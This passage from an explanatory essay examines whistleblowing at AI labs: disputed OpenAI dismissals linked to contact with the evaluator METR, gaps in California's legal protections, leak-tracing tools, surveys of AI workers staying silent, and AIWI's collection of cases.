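The dispute also shows a gap in legal protection. California's rules protect reports to government bodies and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, he would probably have no retaliation claim on that ground, even if everything he said was true and important. Balesni's talks with executives and board members are closer to what the law covers. But he was working on a commitment between companies, and he would have to show that he disclosed a violation or a catastrophic risk.

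Wang wrote that OpenAI had pushed out others before them under suspicious circumstances. An earlier disputed case is OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written an internal memo about what he saw. Mowshowitz warns that this is only Aschenbrenner's side. Two disputed cases don't prove a pattern, but employees who remember Aschenbrenner's case will judge Wang's more harshly.

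### How a disputed dismissal deters other employees

A dismissal can frighten the remaining employees even if it was justified. Suppose an OpenAI researcher thought there was a 20% chance that her employer fires people who raise awkward concerns, and that dismissals like these would be three times as likely at such a company as at a fair one. After hearing about the dismissals, she should raise her estimate to 43%. Her reasoning is sound, but she may still be wrong about OpenAI. Details of what the three dismissed employees did could lower her estimate, but she doesn't have them.

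She also doesn't know what to avoid. Imagine that she deals with outside evaluators in ten different ways, such as joining calls, sending charts and commenting on drafts, and that one of these can now get her fired. Because she doesn't know which one, she may stop all ten, including the nine that OpenAI has no objection to. Korbak and colleagues write that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI could fix much of this problem by publishing the rule, without revealing anything about the three.

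The researchers may have added to the fear they were protesting. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She wanted her former colleagues to take a stand, but a nervous colleague could easily conclude that it was safer to keep quiet. But if the three had said nothing, staff would have heard only the company's version and the rumors.

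The main evidence that staff are afraid is what the three say about their former colleagues. Figures on how many concerns employees raised before and after October would be stronger evidence. Even those figures might not show the change, because employees who still file internal reports may have stopped calling METR.

### Tracing leaks

Fear of being identified may keep people quiet even where nobody has lost a job. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI used a tool to find out which employees had seen leaked information. The press report relied on anonymous insiders, and AIWI did not ask the companies it covers to confirm the facts.

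Each leak makes a tool like this much better at identifying the source. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 200 opened the document behind one news story and 150 opened the document behind another. If the two groups were unrelated, only about six suspects would have opened both documents.

Most or all of those six would be innocent, since a record of who opened a document doesn't show who talked to a journalist. Some people also open a much larger number of sensitive documents than others. A safety evaluator who reads the test results for every model would appear on many of these lists even if they had never leaked anything.

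The tool needs a published story to compare with employees' messages. If the evaluator reports to the attorney general in confidence, there is no such story, although the agency's questions might reveal what it knows. An employee who worries about being traced therefore has a good reason to choose a regulator over a journalist, and the law also protects her better if she does. But she may not see this advantage. If she read about the tool in February and about dismissals over sensitive information in October, she may connect the two, although the researchers' letter doesn't mention the tool.

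### Surveys and case collections

In a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of blacklisting and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

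Readers can't treat 82% as an estimate for AI labs without knowing how many people the agency asked and how it recruited them. "AI workers" could include thousands of people at companies that only build products on top of other companies' models. The figure also includes anyone who stayed silent even once in their career. Because the question covers accuracy and capability too, letting a colleague's inflated sales claim pass would count.

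Even if the figure is right, it may not set AI workers apart. In the 2003 interviews by Milliken and her colleagues, 85% of employees in finance, consulting and other industries said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue. The reasons AI workers gave are more informative than the total, because fear of blacklisting and of losing equity fits a small job market that pays in shares. But respondents can choose only the reasons a questionnaire lists, so it matters whether this one included the belief that speaking up is futile.

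A survey by AIWI and Coventry University, approved by the university's ethics board, may provide better evidence. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers concerns, barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. In June 2026, AIWI was still inviting responses and promising a report.

The survey has to keep respondents anonymous while confirming that they work at a lab. AIWI recruits through channels where it can partly verify who people are, and asks trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may only mean checking for suspiciously fast answers, but a frightened employee who reads the small print might leave the survey. The survey could therefore miss the employees least likely to speak up,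 and it might also attract too many with a grievance.

AIWI's collection of cases has a different bias. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which 6 involve named people and 16 involve anonymous ones. In all six named cases, the person tried internal channels first, then went outside, and some change at the company followed. These outcomes may not be typical, because a report that a company quietly ignored would be less likely to become a well-known case, and a problem that managers quickly fixed might never become public.

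The 16 anonymous cases all reached the public through journalists, mostly within a year. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is far outpacing public disclosure. That comparison is shaky because the collection counts Kokotajlo and the other signers of the 2024 open letter as one named case, and it predates the resignations and dismissals of late 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. Those companies may have more problems than others, more employees willing to talk, or more reporters calling their staff.

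The anonymous cases show that insiders disclose specific facts as well as general warnings. In April 2025, insiders disclosed that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. This is fairly close to what the evaluator knows, but many people could have been the source because a change in the testing schedule affects many teams.

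### What is most likely to go unreported

Concerns about the pace of AI, regulation and military contracts seem the least likely to stay hidden. Hundreds of employees share them and can raise them without revealing a secret or causing a friend to lose a job. Well-known researchers can speak up most easily because other companies would hire them. Cuts to testing or to a safety team probably also become public fairly often, since many people know about them, but more through anonymous sources because managers don't want the public to know.

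Employees are least likely to report a concern that only a few people know about and that implicates a colleague they like. They are even less likely to report it if proving the problem requires confidential records, or if fixing it would delay a launch while a rival catches up. New hires, contractors and people on work visas have the most to fear from raising such a concern. Senior staff have less to fear, but they may be closer to the person responsible and have more influence to protect. After October 2026, employees who work with outside evaluators may also keep more to themselves, even if they still argue freely inside the company.

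This ranking is a judgment based on indirect evidence, because petitions and case collections don't include concerns that nobody reported. Dangers that break no law may be the hardest to learn about. If a dozen people know that a model's safeguards are weak, and their company has described the risk truthfully and decided to launch anyway, a general petition won't reveal the weakness, and most of them would have no legal protection for reporting it.
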